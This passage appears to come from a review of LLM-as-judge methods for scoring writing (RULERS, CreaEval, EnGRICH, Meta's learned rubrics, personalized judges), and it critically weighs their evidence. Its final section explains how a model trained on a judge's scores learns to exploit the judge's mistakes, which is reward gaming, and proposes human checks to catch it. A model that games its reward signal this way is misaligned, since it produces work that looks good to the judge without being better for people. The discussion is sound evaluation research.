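2. **Score with evidence.** The system numbers the text's sentences. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations with sentence numbers. A program checks that the quoted words are in those sentences. The marks then become trait scores. If the five items for a trait get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10, which on a scale of 1 to 6 becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.
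3. **Calibrate to human scores.** A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the trait scores into one number. The system then matches ranks. If a new essay's number is higher than 70% of those for the calibration texts, the essay gets the score at the same point in the human distribution.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four datasets with four judge models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, RULERS agreed with people more closely than the four other methods did, but those methods had no calibration. The table shows a fairer comparison for GPT-4o-mini, using weighted kappa.

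| Texts | One overall score | Same score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone explains about a third of the gain on the two sets of essays and more than half on the other two datasets. The remaining advantage on summaries is about as large as its standard error.

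When the researchers also removed one part at a time, kappa fell by an average across the four datasets of 0.04 without the locked rubric, 0.03 without the quotations and 0.06 without the final matching of ranks. Several of these drops are smaller than their standard errors. Even the weakest reduced version scored 0.66 on the argumentative essays, far above the calibrated overall score.

A likely reason is that the regression on trait scores stayed in place throughout. It can estimate how much weight human raters give each trait, which calibrating a single overall score can't do. A competing checklist method that produced one final score reached only 0.55 on the same essays after calibration. This suggests much of the benefit comes from fitting several scores to human ratings, though no experiment isolates that step.

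Fitting more scores also requires more human data. With only 100 calibration texts, RULERS did worse on summaries (0.34) than the calibrated overall score (0.37), so a researcher with few human ratings may do better with the latter. RULERS uses about 4,800 tokens per argumentative essay, compared with 1,400 for one overall score.

Verified quotations suit consistency well. A program can confirm that Mara's story contains both "had never learned to swim" and "swam out to the sinking boat", and a person can then decide whether they conflict. The same check can confirm that a line quoted as proof of originality appears in the story, but not that the line is original. RULERS treats creativity as a quality of the whole document and has the judge write a short assessment with sample quotations. The gains may not carry over to stories, since none of the four datasets consists of them.

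### Hiding the text from the judge

A judge that reads a long, fluent answer may reward its length or polish. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with CreaEval. One model reads the text and takes notes on each criterion, then a second model uses the rubric to score the notes without seeing the text.

CreaEval's main test used 200 responses to creative problem-solving exercises about the future. Each response has six linked steps, from listing challenges to writing an action plan. The analysing model writes notes on one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Averaged over 20 criteria and four judge models, CreaEval's weighted kappa with human scores was 0.64. The same judges got 0.24 when they scored the responses directly, and a small model trained on part of the dataset got 0.47.

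Wang and colleagues also tried CreaEval on the TTCW stories, scoring them under the test's four headings.

| Method | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Comparison with a reference story | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| CreaEval | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

These are strong results for current judge models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they come from a very small collection, and CreaEval's lead over the reference method on originality is not statistically significant. The kappas are for whole headings, so they can't be compared with the near-zero kappas for single questions in 2023.

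It is less clear that hiding the text caused the improvement. When one model did both the analysis and the scoring, kappa on the problem-solving exercises was 0.21. But that version used about 16,000 tokens per response, compared with CreaEval's 43,000, so it probably did much less analysis. Kappa also depended heavily on how the analysing model worked. Without the summaries of earlier steps, CreaEval's kappa fell to 0.49, and when the model took notes on all six steps at once, it fell to 0.01. In that version, the notes for some criteria were just "yes" or "no".

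The analysing model's notes can also contain judgements. In one example, the notes describe the problem a response focuses on as "a minor issue" of "low importance", and the judge gives the response 6 out of 10 for adequacy. The analysing model has done much of the judging before the judge gives a score. The effect on length bias was also small. The correlation between an action plan's length and its development score was only about 6% lower than with direct scoring.

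Notes on a story have to preserve what makes the writing original. A judge can recognise an unusual form from a note like "the keeper's fuel records appear in random order", but it can't check a claim like "the images are fresh". Requiring quotations in the notes would help, though a few quotations can't convey a story's pacing or voice.

### Adding more judges

CreaEval's four judges agreed with people to almost the same degree, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But all four read the same notes from the analysing model. If that model misses a contradiction, every judge will miss it, and their agreement with each other will make the error look more trustworthy.

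Different judges reading the original text are more independent, but they can still share a preference that people don't have. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* tested whether a set of structured prompts improved AI analysis of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the structured version 16% to 32% higher than an analysis from a single prompt. GPT-5.2 and an open model, GLM-5, also preferred it in all three fields, but four experts who compared the analyses blind were split.

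Four experts are too few to show that the structured prompts didn't help. But a fourth AI judge would probably have agreed with the other three without helping the researchers learn whether experts benefit.

### Training a judge on human critiques

If a judge misapplies a criterion and a clearer rubric doesn't help, a researcher can train it on human judgements. The simplest method rewards the judge whenever it picks the text that people preferred. But a judge that guesses between two texts is right half the time, and training then reinforces any bad reasoning it wrote down.

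Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the reasons as well. They trained judges on 60,000 pairs of texts. People had written critiques for 12,000 of the pairs, and the other 48,000 had only a label for the better text. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the key points that a good comparison should cover. It then labelled each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's explanation, which gives a score of

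F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. An explanation that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The judge gets a reward of 0 for choosing the wrong text, and 1 plus a multiple of this score for choosing the right one. A good explanation can't earn anything if the choice is wrong.

Sometimes the judge gets a pair wrong on every attempt, so the rewards are all equal and it has nothing to learn from. The system then shows the judge which points it missed, but not the right answer, and lets it try again. After training, the judge works without this help.

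The table shows how often the judges chose the preferred text on two writing benchmarks, *LitBench* and WQ-Arena.

| Judge model | Training | *LitBench* | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 62.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Preferences only | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | EnGRICH | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Preferences only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

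The gains on WQ-Arena are modest but useful. On *LitBench*, the critiques added almost nothing, since another method of training Gemma on preferences reached 69.3%. Both judges did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% with only a prompt, even though the training data included *LitBench*'s own training stories.

The explanations improved more clearly. When the researchers removed the reward for key points from Gemma's training, the share of correct choices with unreliable explanations rose from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 decided which explanations were unreliable by comparing them with human critiques, so this result depends on another AI judge. The result also comes from general chatbot answers, not stories.

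### Teaching rubrics to prefer expert writing

Human critiques are expensive, but published expert writing is plentiful. Meta AI used it to correct AI judges' strong bias toward model-written text, which it described on its research blog in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges compared the two versions in both orders and preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged.

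A rubric made the bias worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the AI version scored higher every time. The criteria tended to reward broad coverage and penalise experts for omissions, even deliberate ones. A good introduction doesn't need to summarise every experiment, but a checklist can easily make leaving one out look like a fault.

Meta's remedy is to learn what the rubrics should contain from pairs of expert-written and model-written text. A model revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert text scores higher than the model text. In a preliminary test, the researchers used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which they kept for validation. On those five, the expert text's average score went from 4.2 points below the model text's to 2.76 points above it over seven rounds of revision.

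The labels are based on the assumption that the expert version is always better. A rubric could therefore match the labels by rewarding signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality. The same problem could arise with the film plots that Lu and colleagues labelled. Blind ratings from other experts would show how often the assumption is wrong.

Meta then used the learned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B as a writer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later paper on the method, describes a loop that learns rubrics to separate human text from the current model's text, trains the model to score well on them, and repeats until the rubrics can no longer separate the two. The paper compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them. When the loop stops, there may still be differences that the rubric-writing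 model can't describe, so stopping doesn't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert.

The human test had only 38 judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times. In the other 20, blind readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained model was compared only with its untrained version. They don't show that people liked its writing as much as expert writing, or that the learned rubrics match human ratings in general.

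On Meta's own rubrics, where human writing scores 10, the trained model's stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and its paper sections reached 9.6 on the least favourable of three rubrics. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta attributes the smaller gain partly to the weaker Qwen model that judged the writing during training. Jason Weston, a researcher at Meta, announced the work as a solution to "the AI slop problem", a claim that goes well beyond this evidence.

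### Fitting a judge to one reader

All these methods train or calibrate a judge to match a shared standard. If readers have different tastes, a judge could instead learn to predict one person's answers. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, tried this with five of the TTCW questions. They had three expert answers to each question for each of 48 stories, or 720 judgements in total.

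Their method uses two models. The first predicts an expert's answer twice, once from the story, the question and a number identifying the expert, and once from the story, the question and the expert's written explanation. The difference between the two predictions, called the "curiosity score", measures how much the explanation changed the model's prediction. The second model takes this score, the story and the question, and predicts yes or no.

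With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the predictions had a kappa of 0.43 with the experts' answers, compared with 0.17 for a model trained to produce the answer and explanation directly. The new method also did better on a question left out of training (0.51 against 0.24). GPT-5, given one example of an expert's answer, answered "no" too often and did much worse.

These gains are hard to trust, because the formula for the curiosity score includes the expert's explanation of the same answer the judge has to predict. If an expert writes that a story's form is completely conventional, the answer is obvious. According to the paper, the judge needs only the story and question in use, but the formula doesn't work without the explanation. If the test scores relied on the experts' explanations, the judge had strong hints that nobody would have for a new story.

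Ten experts answered the TTCW questions, but the model uses only the identifying numbers 1, 2 and 3, so at least one number must stand for several people. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the judge learned individual tastes.

The idea could still work for someone with hundreds of past decisions, such as a magazine editor. A fair test would hold back whole stories, give the judge no explanations for them, and compare it with a judge trained on everyone's ratings. The editor should also rate some stories twice, because a judge can't reliably predict ratings that the editor wouldn't repeat.

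### When the judge's score becomes a training target

Many researchers now use judges to train models as well as to evaluate them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, uses rubric scores as rewards. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates.

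Suppose a judge wrongly adds a point for originality whenever a story ends with a solemn reflection on the sea. If 5 of 100 old stories end this way, the mistake raises the average score by only 0.05 and barely affects the judge's agreement with people. If a model trained on the judge's scores then ends 90 of 100 new stories this way, the mistake raises their average by 0.90. The earlier comparison with people no longer describes how well the judge works, even though the judge hasn't changed.

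Calibration can fail for the same reason. RULERS assigns each text a human score based on where it ranks among the calibration texts. If training pushes nearly every new story above the best calibration text, nearly every story will get the top score. Hong and colleagues also warn that a transparent, standardised judge may be easier to exploit, and recommend regular rubric reviews and human spot checks.

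Li, Wang and colleagues used their judges to train a small Qwen model and then tested it on Arena-Hard and IFEval. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare answers, while IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Judge used for training | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| Trained on preferences only | 19.2 | 83.7 |
| EnGRICH | 21.4 | 87.1 |

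Training with the preference-only judge improved the result from another AI judge but slightly worsened the result checked by a program. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it shows why a second AI judge isn't a sufficient test. Training with EnGRICH improved both results, which is better evidence of a real gain. No such program exists for creativity, so people have to do the independent check.

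Using a different judge for the final evaluation catches some problems, but not if both judges use the same flawed rubric. Meta used a Qwen model as the judge during training and GPT-5.6 afterwards. Both judges used learned rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge may still favour their own model.

It is safer to collect new human ratings after every substantial round of training. People should rate a random sample of outputs, to estimate the judge's overall accuracy, and a separate set of the outputs the judge scored highest, where training is most likely to have exploited the judge's mistakes. They should also compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the newer outputs, the researcher should stop training and fix the judge before using its scores again.
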